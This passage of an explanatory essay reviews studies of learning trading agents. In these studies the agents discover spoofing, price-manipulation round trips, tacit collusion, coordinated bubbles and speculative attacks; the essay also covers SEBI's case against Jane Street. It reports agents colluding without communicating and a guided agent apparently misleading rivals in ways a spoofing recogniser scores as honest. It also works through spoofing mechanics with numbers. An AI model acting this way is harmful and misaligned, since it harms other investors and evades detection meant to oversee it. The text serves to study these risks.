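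Every contract has someone on the other side. A single trader who held all of those opposing positions would have good reason to push the benchmark back, but if they are spread over thousands of small investors, none of them loses enough to make moving it back worthwhile.

### The allegations against Jane Street

Jane Street is an American firm that trades with its own money and relies heavily on algorithms. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, issued an interim order accusing four Jane Street entities of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. It did so without hearing them first. According to Kansal (2025), a lawyer who summarised the order for an Oxford University law blog, SEBI found that trades on 18 days when index options expired, between January 2023 and March 2025, had distorted the index to benefit the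 firm's much larger options positions.

In the order's example, from 17 January 2024, the group allegedly bought over ₹4,370 crore (roughly $500 million) of the index's shares and related futures in the first half of the session, as The Tribune's *SEBI imposes highest ever penalty of Rs 4843.57 crore on Jane Street* reports. SEBI alleges that these purchases held the index up while the group took a larger position in options that would gain from a fall. A higher index makes put options (rights to sell) cheaper and lets a trader sell call options (rights to buy) for more. Later that day, the group allegedly sold the shares and futures, which pushed the index down.

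SEBI said the entities lost nearly ₹2 billion over 15 days of such trading, according to Informist's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation*. SEBI argued that they accepted these losses as a cost of the scheme, so it did not subtract them when calculating the amount to impound. The order also alleges that the firm manipulated a broader index, the Nifty 50, at least three times after receiving a warning letter.

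SEBI impounded ₹4,843.57 crore, or more than $550 million. That is about 24 times the losses Informist reports, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the impounded sum covers all the alleged violations and the losses cover only those 15 days. SEBI is holding the money as alleged unlawful gains while the case continues, although The Tribune's headline calls it a penalty.

### The defence and the proceedings

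Jane Street denied the allegations before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, as Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported in October. It says the trades were index arbitrage. Suppose options imply a price of 101 for an index whose shares cost 100. An arbitrageur buys the shares and takes an options position that gains if the index falls. If the two positions are the same size, gains on one cancel losses on the other whichever way the index moves, and the arbitrageur keeps the difference of 1. It is therefore normal for arbitrageurs to hold shares and options that gain from opposite moves in the index, and their trading helps bring the two prices together.

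The relative size of the share and options positions is harder for the defence to explain. Suppose a trader buys $100 million of shares and takes options that gain as much from a small fall as a $500 million short position would. If the index falls by 1%, the trader loses $1 million on the shares and makes $5 million on the options. Arbitrage accounts for $100 million of the options position, and the other $400 million is a bet on a fall. Such a bet is legal if the trader simply expects the index to drop. SEBI therefore has to connect the bet to the share trades, for example by showing that the trades moved the index and made little sense without the options. The extent to which it must also prove intent is a separate legal question.

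The ban on trading was short. SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) said on 21 July that the restrictions would lapse once Jane Street put the money in an escrow account, which it did. Since then, much of the dispute has been over documents. In September 2026 the firm told the tribunal that earlier investigations by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). If that is right, investigators who looked closely at the trading did not find it obviously improper.

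Jane Street also wants SEBI to hand over order logs showing counterparties, times, prices and quantities. SEBI answered that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trades, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). According to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026), SEBI told the tribunal that Jane Street was asking for an "absurd" amount of data, and that it had removed the counterparties' names because it did not allege that they had colluded with the firm.

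Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal reserved its order on 21 October 2026, meaning it would announce its decision later. That decision concerns access to the records, not whether Jane Street manipulated the index. SEBI described the case as still at the investigative stage.

SEBI has also acted against smaller traders. In September it accused two related companies of using alternating futures trades to distort prices and profit on options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). The companies allegedly chose smaller and less liquid shares, whose prices take less money to move.

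### How the two mechanisms differ

In both the simulation and SEBI's account, a trader accepts losses in one market to gain more on a larger position tied to it. But the simulated agent already holds its contracts at the start and pushes the benchmark in one direction until the end. It doesn't have to mislead anybody, because every trade it makes at a bad price automatically enters the average. The alleged scheme in India depended on option traders treating the raised index as genuine, because otherwise they would not have traded at prices that favoured Jane Street. A trader who already held the options and pushed the index only while its settlement value was being set would be much closer to the simulated agent.

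The alleged scheme would also be harder to learn. An agent would have to buy shares at a loss, build the options position while the index was high, and then sell the shares. It would see little profit until the last step. With options that expire weekly, it would get only about 50 tries a year, which is very few for an agent starting from nothing. It would probably have to learn in a simulator whose option traders reacted to the index as real ones do.

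Nobody has shown that a learning agent chose the Jane Street trades. The firm's use of algorithms doesn't show it, because an algorithm can follow rules that people wrote, and SEBI alleges a coordinated strategy, which sounds more like a human plan. If SEBI proves its case, it will have shown that a trader could make a great deal of money in a real market by moving an index. An agent rewarded for the combined profit on shares and options would then have had an incentive to learn the same trades. Nobody could tell from the order logs now in dispute whether an agent had learned them.

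## Agents that learned to manipulate prices through their orders

A trader who moves a benchmark by buying and selling has to accept bad prices to do it. An order that nobody accepts costs almost nothing, yet other traders see it in the order book and may change their own prices in response. Spoofers such as Navinder Sarao exploit this by placing orders they mean to cancel. Several researchers have studied whether an agent rewarded only for profit would learn to spoof without being told to.

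### How a false order makes money

Suppose the best bid for a share is $50.00 and the best ask is $50.02, with 500 shares on each side. A spoofer wants to sell 100 shares. Selling at once brings $50.00 a share, while an offer at $50.02 has to wait behind the 500 shares already there. The spoofer offers the shares at $50.02 and also places an order to buy 5,000 shares at $50.00. Programs that predict prices from the order book now detect orders to buy 5,500 shares and to sell only 600. They predict a rise and buy at $50.02, and their buying reaches the spoofer's 100 shares. The spoofer then cancels the large order. This earns $2 more than selling at once, and a program can repeat it all day.

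If somebody sells to the large order before the spoofer cancels it, the spoofer could be left with 5,000 unwanted shares worth $250,000. The buyers already bidding $50.00 give some protection, because a seller has to trade with them first.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured how the chance of selling shares on Nasdaq in April 2023 varied with the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. When the volume at the best ask was more than twice that at the best bid, an offer to sell Apple shares at the best ask had a 10.5% chance of finding a buyer within a second. When the volume at the best bid was more than twice that at the best ask, the chance was 19.1%.

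American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, notes that merely reckless trading does not count as spoofing under the regulator's guidance, so an agent that learns to spoof without its owner's knowledge may not break this rule.

### Spoofing as a ready-made choice

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presents an early model. A trader moves around a small grid whose squares represent different holdings, and tries to reach the most valuable one in a rising market. A blocked square represents a contract that is hard to buy because few people trade it. Honest and manipulative moves cost the same, but a manipulative move can shift the block out of the way.

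When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues calculated the best policy, spoofing was among the best moves in most squares. Spoofing disappeared from the policy when they raised the cost of manipulative moves from 1 to as much as 4.53 to represent fines, but it remained when they made those moves less reliable, even when the moves shifted the block only one time in ten.

This model can show when a trader would choose spoofing, but not whether an agent would discover it, because the researchers had already included spoofing in the list of moves. They also say they chose a grid on which manipulation could be the best policy.

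### An agent that came to spoof unprompted

Byrd gave an agent only ordinary actions. The simulated exchange had 1,000 traders who made their own estimates of the share's value and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. Before training anything, Byrd added a hand-coded spoofer to check that spoofing could work there. It bought shares, placed large bids just below the best bid, waited for the fast traders to push the price up, then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. It made about $89,000 per simulated day.

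Byrd used this spoofer's orders to train a recogniser, a neural network that scores a sequence of 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). The data contained 2.6 million sequences, about 3.2% of them from the spoofer. On sequences not used in training, the chosen network missed only one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of roughly 505,000 honest ones.

A Q-learning agent then took the spoofer's place. It could buy immediately, place a bid slightly below the market, sell everything it owned, cancel or renew its bids, or do nothing. Its reward was its realised profit, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. After ten simulated days of training, it was buying shares, placing bids it didn't need, and selling into the rise. The recogniser gave its actions an average score of 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a spoofing policy that Byrd wrote by hand using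 the same set of actions.

The agent made about $24,000 a day with bids for 750 shares, $121,000 with 1,500 and $62,000 with 2,500. It earned more than the hand-coded spoofer at four of the six bid sizes tested. A version that could not leave bids waiting in the order book made only $405 a day, and its spoofing score was almost zero.

The fast traders lost money as a result. Judging by Byrd's averages, the ten of them together lost about $7 million a day when the agent bid for 2,500 shares. The agent gained less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 other traders, who traded at prices that the fast traders had got wrong.

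### Using the recogniser to discourage spoofing

Byrd next used the recogniser to guide training, in two ways. *Reward shaping* multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by 1 minus the spoofing score, so a sale that scored 0.9 earned only a tenth of its usual reward. *Action reranking* left the reward alone but made the agent less likely to choose an action that would raise the score. The results per simulated day were:

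| Agent | Spoofing score | Agent's profit | Average fast trader's loss, excluding the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to leave bids waiting | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Unguided | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Guided by reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Guided by action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Guidance therefore cost the agent about two-thirds of its profit. The cost looks higher when compared with the unguided agent's best result, the $121,000 it made with bids for 1,500 shares. Guidance also ended the unguided agent's occasional huge losses, which probably happened when someone accepted its false bids.

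Byrd concludes that the guided agents make good profits without learning to spoof, defining spoofing as a high score from the recogniser. But the last column of the table shows that, with action reranking, the fast traders still lost about 47 times as much as they did against the agent that couldn't leave bids waiting. Together they lost over thirty times what the guided agent earned, so most of their losses can't have come from honest trades with it. They were probably still misreading its bids. The agent may have learned to mislead them in ways that the recogniser scores as honest, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

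Spoofing would also be harder for the recogniser to detect on a real exchange. Its final version uses only whether each action places or cancels an order, and whether the order is to buy or sell. That was enough in a simulation where the spoofer's pattern of actions was unusual, but real dealers constantly cancel orders for honest reasons. Public market data don't show which orders come from the same trader, so only the firm itself, its broker or the exchange could run such a check.

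### A market maker with unwanted inventory

Cartea and colleagues study a market maker, a dealer who earns the spread. They don't train a particular algorithm. They work out the best policy mathematically, and infer that any algorithm able to find the best policy will follow it. The market maker's objective is to maximise

$$E\left[\sum_{t} \delta^t \left(Y_t - \alpha q_{t+1}^2\right)\right]$$

where Y is the change in wealth at each step, q is the inventory of shares (negative if the market maker is short), and δ makes later results count for less. The number α measures aversion to holding inventory, since a large holding loses a lot if the price moves the wrong way.

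The algorithm can place a small or large limit order on either side, trade at once with a market order, or do nothing. Limit orders expire after one step if nobody accepts them. A large buy order and a small sell order are each harmless alone, but the algorithm can combine them to spoof, even if spoofing isn't included as a separate action. When it wants to sell, it first places the large buy order and then the small sell order. This can be profitable because other traders take time to react, so the order book is still tilted towards buying when the algorithm makes its real offer.

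In the model, the best policy manipulates more often as the market maker's tolerance for inventory grows, even though a less tolerant one is in a greater hurry to sell. Suppose the market maker owns two shares and wants none, so its penalty is 4α per step. Selling one share lowers the penalty to α. If it first tilts the book with a large buy order, somebody may sell to that order, leaving it with three shares and a penalty of 9α. A very averse market maker avoids that risk and sells at once with a market order. A less averse one offers a share at the best ask and waits, and one with still less aversion can accept the risk of tilting the book first. A market maker with almost no aversion may simply keep buying.

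In some cases the algorithm benefits if somebody accepts the false order, because it has then bought at the bid and has a better chance of selling at the ask, which would earn it the whole spread. In *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) reserves the word "spoofing" for cases where the algorithm does better if nobody accepts. In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) point out that a ban defined by the intent to cancel misses other kinds of manipulation through orders.

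The main condition for profitable manipulation, which is easy to check, is that offers to sell are filled more often than offers to buy when the book has mostly buy orders, and less often when it has mostly sell orders. García Arenas finds this in all six Nasdaq shares examined, and for each share there is a range of α in which the best policy is to manipulate. The result also depends on the spread, because if it were zero, the market maker could sell at once for the same price, and a false order would only add risk.

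Manipulation is somewhat safer in the model than in practice, because at most one unit of a large order can trade, while in a real market a single seller might take all of it. When Cartea and colleagues add a second market maker, the two algorithms can learn to coordinate, with one selling into the false demand that the other creates.

### Buying slowly and selling at once

An agent can also manipulate a price with real trades and no side bet if small trades move the price more per share than large ones do. Suppose a trade of n shares moves the price by √n cents, and the trade takes place at the new price. An agent buys nine shares one at a time. Each purchase raises the price by a cent, so the agent pays a total of 45 cents more than nine shares cost at the start. It then sells all nine together, which lowers the price by only 3 cents, to 6 cents above the start. The sale brings in 54 cents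 more than the shares cost at the start, so the agent makes a profit of 9 cents. If price impact were proportional to trade size, the sale would return the price to its starting level, and the agent would lose 45 cents.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, published in July, tested whether an agent would find such round trips. In their model, buying or selling v units moves the price permanently by

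$$\theta\,|v|^{0.1}$$

so a trade 1,000 times as large moves the price only about twice as far. Each trade also has a temporary cost that grows with the square of its size, and random noise moves the price at every step. The agent has 21 steps and must end with no inventory. It sees only the time, its inventory and the price, and it trains on 500 simulated episodes.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with direct optimisation, which calculates a strategy from the equations. One optimiser used the true equations. Others started with only the form of the equations and estimated the numbers in them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The table gives average results over 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths of a unit of cash. An asterisk marks a profit statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

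| Method | Low noise | Medium noise | Realistic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation with the true equations | 23* | 25 | 48 |
| Optimisation with estimates from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Optimisation with estimates from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Reinforcement learning from 500 episodes | 5* | 5* | 11 |

The researchers repeated each of the two estimated versions 100 times with fresh samples, so a single asterisk couldn't summarize the results of either. At low noise, even the better version made a distinguishable profit in at most 36 of the 100 repetitions.

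The answer to the paper's question is yes when prices are fairly calm. The agent made small but steady profits and beat an optimiser that had the right equations and the same number of samples. The optimiser did badly because noise made its estimates inaccurate. At realistic noise levels, it estimated the exponent from 500 orders as 0.99, when the true value was 0.1. However, the comparison slightly favours the agent because it could choose its own experiments, while the optimiser learned only from steady purchases.

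No method made a distinguishable profit at the realistic noise level, which Tsaknaki and colleagues based on Microsoft's shares. The manipulation still has value, because noise hides the average profit without reducing it. Based on the figures for the optimiser with the true equations, about 50,000 round trips would reveal the profit, so an automated firm might notice it even though a person never would.

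The reward, as printed in the paper, also has a problem, because it adds the value of whatever the agent buys even though buying uses up cash. The trained agent bought for 20 steps and then sold everything at the end, as the rules required. When the researchers reversed the sign, it sold first. The reward thus pushed the agent to build up a position in one direction, and the rules forced it to close that position. The agent mainly learned for itself how gently to trade, which is less than the paper's conclusion suggests.

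### How liquidity limits spoofing

Gu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, simulated nine markets that differed only in how closely a market maker packed its orders around the share's fair value. Half of the 24 ordinary traders learned from the order book and half ignored it. The spoofer was programmed to always place a false order to buy 200 units and a real order to sell one. Its learning version chose only the price of the real order.

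Spoofing earned much less in the more liquid markets. When false demand raised other traders' bids, the market maker's offers were usually cheaper than the spoofer's and sold first. Traders who read the order book could also see from those offers that plenty of units were for sale near fair value. In the least liquid market, the spoofer did best by asking 140 ticks (the smallest price steps) above its estimate of fair value. In the most liquid, it did best by asking only 10 ticks above, so it had to rely on frequent small gains. Visiting the market about three times as often also helped more there, raising the spoofer's profit by 34.5%, compared with 12.6% in the least liquid market.

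Yet spoofing made some profit in all nine markets. Gu and colleagues charge the spoofer no fees or fines, and including them might remove the remaining profit in the most liquid markets. Liquidity tends to disappear in a crisis, as it did in May 2010, so spoofing would become more profitable just when false signals could do the most damage.

### Whether real markets have the same weakness

One objection is that the agents found only the manipulation that the researchers' designs made possible. Byrd's fast traders follow fixed rules and keep trading on the order book's signals while each loses hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. A real firm would switch such a program off. Tsaknaki and colleagues chose a price-impact formula that allows profitable round trips, and they accept that learning doesn't create manipulation where none is possible. The objection is right about the size of the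 profits, which depends on how easily the simulated traders are misled.

It is weaker against the claim that real traders can be misled at all. García Arenas, citing the Dutch regulator, notes that trading algorithms rely on the balance of the order book. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, use the size and position of new orders on real cryptocurrency exchanges to predict price moves. People also keep spoofing. Byrd cites evidence that spoofing was widespread on the Korea Exchange, and counts 16 American cases filed and resolved in 2020, one settled for $920 million. Traders could protect themselves by ignoring the book, but they would lose useful information, since most orders in it are presumably genuine.

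The Nasdaq figures are also inconclusive, because they cover order-book imbalances from any cause, which would usually have been real supply or demand. Other traders might react less to one agent's false order, especially if it used the same trick every few seconds. Testing this directly would require spoofing a real market.

A developer could make this mistake without simulating any gullible traders. Suppose the developer uses the Nasdaq figures to build a simulator in which the chance of selling depends on the tilt of the book, and the agent's own large orders can change that tilt. An agent trained there could learn to manipulate even though the data were accurate, because the simulator wrongly assumes that a tilt the agent creates has the same effect as any other. The agent would then place false orders in the real market, at least at first, even if real traders were too wary for those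 orders to be profitable.

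## Learning speculators that collude and build bubbles

The two market makers in Cartea and colleagues' model could learn to coordinate through false orders. Speculators who place only genuine orders can also gain from coordinating, for example by holding back from competing with one another, or by pushing a price away from its value together and then reversing their trades. People usually have to communicate to do this, which leaves evidence that investigators can find. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning agents would learn to hold back from competing without communicating.

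### What speculators gain by holding back

Suppose an asset is usually worth $100, but today it is worth $112 and only two speculators know this. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. Their profits depend on how much each of them buys:

| Units bought by A and B | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | $108 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 and 3 | $106 | $18 | $18 |
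| 4 and 3 | $107 | $20 | $15 |

If each speculator maximizes only its own profit, both buy 4 units, because neither can then earn more by changing its order alone. In a cartel, each would buy 3 and both would earn more, but either could gain by buying 4 while the other bought 3. Dou and colleagues say speculators collude, whether or not they intend to, when they earn more than they would under competition and any one of them could gain for a single period by trading more aggressively at the others' expense.

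Their simulated market extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. Each period has a new asset with a random value, such as an option about to expire. Two speculators know the value, while noise traders buy or sell at random. A third group ignores news, buying when the price is below the asset's average value and selling when it is above. Dou and colleagues use this group to represent retail investors who trade on price charts and institutions that hedge. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against pricing errors.

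Each speculator is a separate agent rewarded only for its own profit. It observes the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value, then chooses among 15 order sizes. With 31 possible prices and 10 possible values, it must learn 46,500 estimates, one for every order size in every situation. It chooses orders at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times and continued each run until no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods.

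### Punishment that nobody planned

With little noise trading, the agents' profits ended about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. This was only about 10% more than they would have earned under competition, because even a perfect cartel earns little more than competitors do. In the example, competitors earn $16 each and cartel members earn $18, so three-quarters of the way is $17.50.

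They did this with a *price-trigger strategy*. Speculators can't see each other's orders, but if the last price moved a long way towards the asset's value, somebody probably traded aggressively. While price moves stay moderate, all the speculators keep trading cautiously. After a large move, they all trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profits and so discourages any of them from trading aggressively in the first place.

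Dou and colleagues tested the trained agents for this by adding an unexpected noise order that moved the price against them. When the order was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the agents didn't react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both agents traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts in all three cases, and a little more aggressively in the period after that. The researchers also forced one agent to trade too much for a single period. It gained and the other lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and both lost.

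The most convincing test was to retrain the agents without showing them the last price. Their extra profit fell to zero. Agents that just happened to trade gently would not have needed that price.

Agents can end up punishing each other without any concept of punishment. Early in training, each agent faces a rival that trades at random, and aggressive orders do well. Both agents therefore begin to trade aggressively, which shrinks their profits and lowers their estimates of what aggressive orders earn. Through occasional experiments, both then learn that gentle orders earn more after a moderate price move. Once both trade gently, the price keeps moving moderately, so gentle orders keep earning more. After a large price move, both agents still trade aggressively because they have found nothing better, and this leftover habit works as the punishment.

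### Collusion by mistake

With heavy noise trading, the last price reveals very little about what the speculators did. Dou and colleagues prove that a price-trigger strategy can't sustain collusion in such a market, even among perfectly rational speculators. Yet the agents again earned profits well above the competitive level.

The cause was a flaw in how they learned. Suppose an aggressive order earns $10 on average and a gentle one earns $8. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the agent, the aggressive order loses money, and the agent's estimate for it might drop to $5. The agent then switches to the gentle order and rarely tries the aggressive one again, so the estimate stays too low. If the noise instead helps the agent, its estimate might rise to $15, but it then repeats the order, gets ordinary results, and the estimate returns to about $10. Bad luck therefore has a longer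 effect than good luck, especially on estimates for aggressive orders, because their results vary most.

Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategy. The agents behave as if they were averse to risk, although their reward doesn't penalise it. When the researchers forced one agent to trade too much in the noisy market, the other didn't respond. Extra profits were high when noise was low or high. They were lower in between, where prices were too noisy for punishment to work but not noisy enough to make the agents very cautious.

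This mistake also appeared when few investors ignored the news, as well as under heavy noise. When there are few such investors, the market maker concentrates on getting the price right, so speculators have to keep their orders small to avoid revealing what they know. With such small orders, noise again dominates the price.

Each agent in the noisy market fails to maximize its reward, since its profit would rise if it traded more aggressively while the other stayed cautious. Its owner may never notice, because the agent makes more money than it would if every agent had learned properly. An owner who corrected one agent would earn more for a while, but all the owners would earn less if every agent were corrected.

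### Who pays for it

In the simulation with little noise, each agent made about 54 units of money per period, and investors who ignored the news lost about 108. With heavy noise, the agents made the same amount, but those investors lost 88 and noise traders lost 20. Collusion accounts for only a small part of these losses. With little noise, the agents would have made roughly nine-tenths of their profit under competition too, because they knew what the asset was worth.

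Collusion may distort prices more than it raises profits. In the example, speculators who earn $17.50 each are buying 3.5 units each, which brings the price to $107, $5 below the true value. Competition would bring it to $108, $4 below the true value. Collusion therefore makes the pricing error 25% larger, while profits are only about 9% higher. In the simulations, too, when there was more collusion, prices were further from the true value and less informative, and liquidity was lower. Dou and colleagues also increased the number of speculators from two to as many as nine. With little noise, collusion weakened once there were more than four speculators, and with heavy noise it weakened as soon as there were more than two.

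Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent. This objection to the word seems fair, especially for agents that are cautious only by mistake. Dou and colleagues accept that earlier research on pricing algorithms might not count that case as collusion either. But investors who trade at worse prices lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called. Competition law mostly depends on finding communication or shared intent, so it would be hard to apply to agents that coordinate without either, which is the possibility that worried Hall.

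These agents don't enlarge a shock. They trade too little on what they know, so prices move less than they should.

### Building a bubble together

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the second study by the same three economists, describes a market where speculators can profit from moving prices too far. The market has a few informed speculators, positive-feedback investors who chase prices, and arbitrageurs with limited capacity to trade against mispricing. The speculators can build a bubble by buying together, then unwind their positions together. They can also build a negative bubble by selling until the price is well below value, then buy back.

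This simplified version uses invented numbers. A share is worth $100, and every unit traded moves the price by $1:

| Trade | Price afterwards |
|---|---|
| Two speculators buy 5 units each | $110 |
| Feedback investors respond to the $10 rise by buying 8 units | $118 |
| The speculators sell their 10 units | $108 |
| Arbitrageurs sell 8 units | $100 |

The speculators buy at an average of $105, sell at an average of $113 and make $80 between them. The feedback investors pay an average of $114 for shares worth $100, so they lose $112. Arbitrageurs make the other $32. If the arbitrageurs had sold their 8 units as soon as the feedback investors bought, the price would have stayed at $110, and the speculators would have sold at the same average price they paid. The scheme works only because arbitrageurs can't or won't trade enough at the right time.

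Dou identifies two obstacles to this kind of coordination. First, the plan becomes unattractive once the bubble exists, because each speculator wants to sell before the other. At $118, a speculator who sells 5 units first makes $52.50, while the other makes only $27.50. Second, punishment is weak if no large bubble forms. A threat to dump shares would worry a speculator who has bought many of them at a high price, but not one who never joined in.

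Agents in the simulations still overcame both obstacles by using a more complicated form of price trigger, but they needed a more capable algorithm to do it. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes ordinary Q-learning as "reactive" because the agent only responds to past outcomes. The second study used "coupled" Q-learning, also called AI planning, which gives the agent some structure for anticipating events. This should help with a bubble, because the first step looks like a mistake. Paying $105 for a share worth $100 makes sense only to an agent that considers how others will respond. Reactive Q-learners behaved differently in the same comparison.

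Goldstein illustrates the cycle with a rise in an asset's true value. The agents buy heavily, pushing the price above the new value, and feedback investors follow. The agents then sell, and the price falls back to the new value even though that value hasn't dropped. According to Dou, agents converged on such strategies when feedback trading was strong, and made the market significantly more fragile. The size of the swings in a real market would depend on how many investors chase prices and how much capital is available to bet against them.

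This is the closest that agents in a simulated market have come to creating the shock they profit from. In Goldstein's illustration, something outside the market starts the price rise, and the agents have learned to amplify it. But the agents alone cause the fall that follows, by building the bubble and then selling.

### Older theories of the same behaviour

Long before anyone trained an agent that built bubbles, economists had shown in theory that rational traders might do the same. A traditional argument held that profitable speculation must steady prices, because speculators make money by buying when prices are low and selling when they are high. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, a 1990 paper by Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann, showed that this argument can fail if some investors buy after prices rise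 and sell after they fall.

Suppose news that will raise a share's value from $100 to $110 becomes public tomorrow, but speculators learn it today. For every dollar the price rises today, feedback investors will buy half a unit tomorrow. Other investors will sell one unit tomorrow for every dollar the price exceeds $110. Without speculators, the price would rise to $110 tomorrow, but their buying raises it to $120 today. At that price, feedback investors will want to buy 10 units tomorrow and other investors will want to sell 10, so the price can stay at $120 until the effect wears off. If today's price were below $120, tomorrow's price would be higher than today's, so another speculator could profit by buying.

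In De Long and his colleagues' model, each speculator is too small to move the price alone, but competition among them pushes it up without any need to coordinate. Dou's speculators are few and large, so they have to work out who sells first, but they can also plan the whole cycle and keep more of the gain.

In *Predatory Trading* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Heje Pedersen studied traders who exploit another trader's need to sell. If one large trader has to sell, others who know it sell at the same time and buy back later. The price falls further than it would from the forced sale alone, and the distressed trader gets less for its assets. The paper also shows that a trader can profit by triggering another trader's crisis. The people who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987 exploited forced sales, and Hall's Flo triggered a crisis in the earlier short-selling example.

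In a 2007 model by Bruce Carlin, Miguel Sousa Lobo and S. Viswanathan, large traders usually avoid preying on each other because they will meet again, but they turn predatory when the stakes are high enough. Their restraint depends on the threat of punishment, as it does for Dou and colleagues' agents in the quiet market. An investigator who saw such agents avoid predation for years could not conclude that they would do so in a crisis.

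These theories assume traders who understand their situation. A simulation can help show whether agents without that understanding would find the same strategies. The bubble study offers evidence that they would learn to manipulate feedback investors. It isn't direct evidence that they would learn to force a particular fund to sell, because none of the traders Dou describes is a forced seller.

### Learning to attack

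A currency peg or a bank may survive if a few speculators bet against it, but fail if many do. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) put Q-learning agents into a standard model of this problem, in which each speculator decides whether to attack, and attacking is profitable only if enough others join. Investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund face a choice with the same structure.

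Suppose attacking costs each of two speculators $4 and pays each $10 if both attack. If both attack, each gains $6, but a lone attacker loses $4. Both attacking and both staying out are stable outcomes, since neither speculator would gain by switching alone. Theory doesn't determine which will happen. Yang cites an experiment in which human participants coordinated on a crisis only 12% of the time when everyone knew the payoff.

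Yang's agents could converge on a crisis without any information about the state of the economy. The example suggests one way this might happen. While its rival is still choosing at random, an agent that attacks is equally likely to gain $6 or lose $4. It gains $1 on average, so both agents may learn to attack before either stops experimenting. If a joint attack paid $7 instead of $10, attacking would lose 50 cents on average, and they would probably learn to stay out. Yang did find that agents attack more readily if they keep exploring longer or give new experience less weight.

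In another version, each agent received a private, inexact signal of how much a successful attack would pay, and learned to attack when the signal was high enough. People become very cautious when their information is poor. The agents attacked more often than people do in that case, apparently because they overestimated how often others would attack, but they were still more cautious than theory predicts for rational traders. With accurate information, they could be too aggressive and attack when they should expect to lose money.

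With better private information, the agents waited for a stronger signal before attacking, so Yang suggests that more transparency could make crises caused by AI less likely. Public signals could also make attacks rarer, but they made their timing harder to predict. The agents sometimes coordinated on irrelevant noise as well, which could set off a crisis if enough of them had learned to treat it as a signal to attack.

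Yang's agents cause a shock instead of amplifying one. However, Yang gave them two choices, one of which was to attack, much as Martínez-Miranda and colleagues put spoofing on their trader's list of moves. The experiment can show that learners coordinate on an attack, but not that they would invent one. Yang also infers that crises caused by AI are rare today because training is expensive. A simpler explanation is that few firms let agents decide trades.

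### Whether this would survive outside the simulation

Dou and colleagues' agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods of learning to settle. At one decision per second during New York's trading hours, that would take about three to 8,500 years. A firm could instead train its agent in a simulation, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. Their own experiments took at most six hours each on a cluster with 400 processor cores.

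Simulation solves the problem of time, but a firm doesn't have its rivals' agents, so it would probably train against copies of its own. The copies could learn to punish each other for price moves above a certain size, but another firm's agent might ignore those moves or punish much smaller ones. Shared software would make this mismatch less likely. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues say that using identical algorithms with identical settings helps agents collude, though it isn't strictly necessary. They also say that firms might end up with similar agents by building on the same underlying models.

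Rivals would also want a share of the profit. In the first example, two colluding speculators buy 3 units each and make $18 each. If a third speculator who knows the asset's value buys 3 more, the price rises to $109 and each of the three makes only $9. Dou and colleagues' results for up to nine speculators suggest that new entrants weaken collusion without necessarily ending it. In their earlier draft, they also argue that a firm is unlikely to adopt a better algorithm to beat the cautious ones, since its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's extra profit would disappear. That risk might restrain a firm in the group, but not a newcomer, which has no extra profit to lose.

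The entry of new traders into the market is less reassuring about bubbles. More well-funded arbitrageurs would make bubbles harder to build, but more speculators might not, because in De Long and his colleagues' theory, competition among speculators pushes the price too high.

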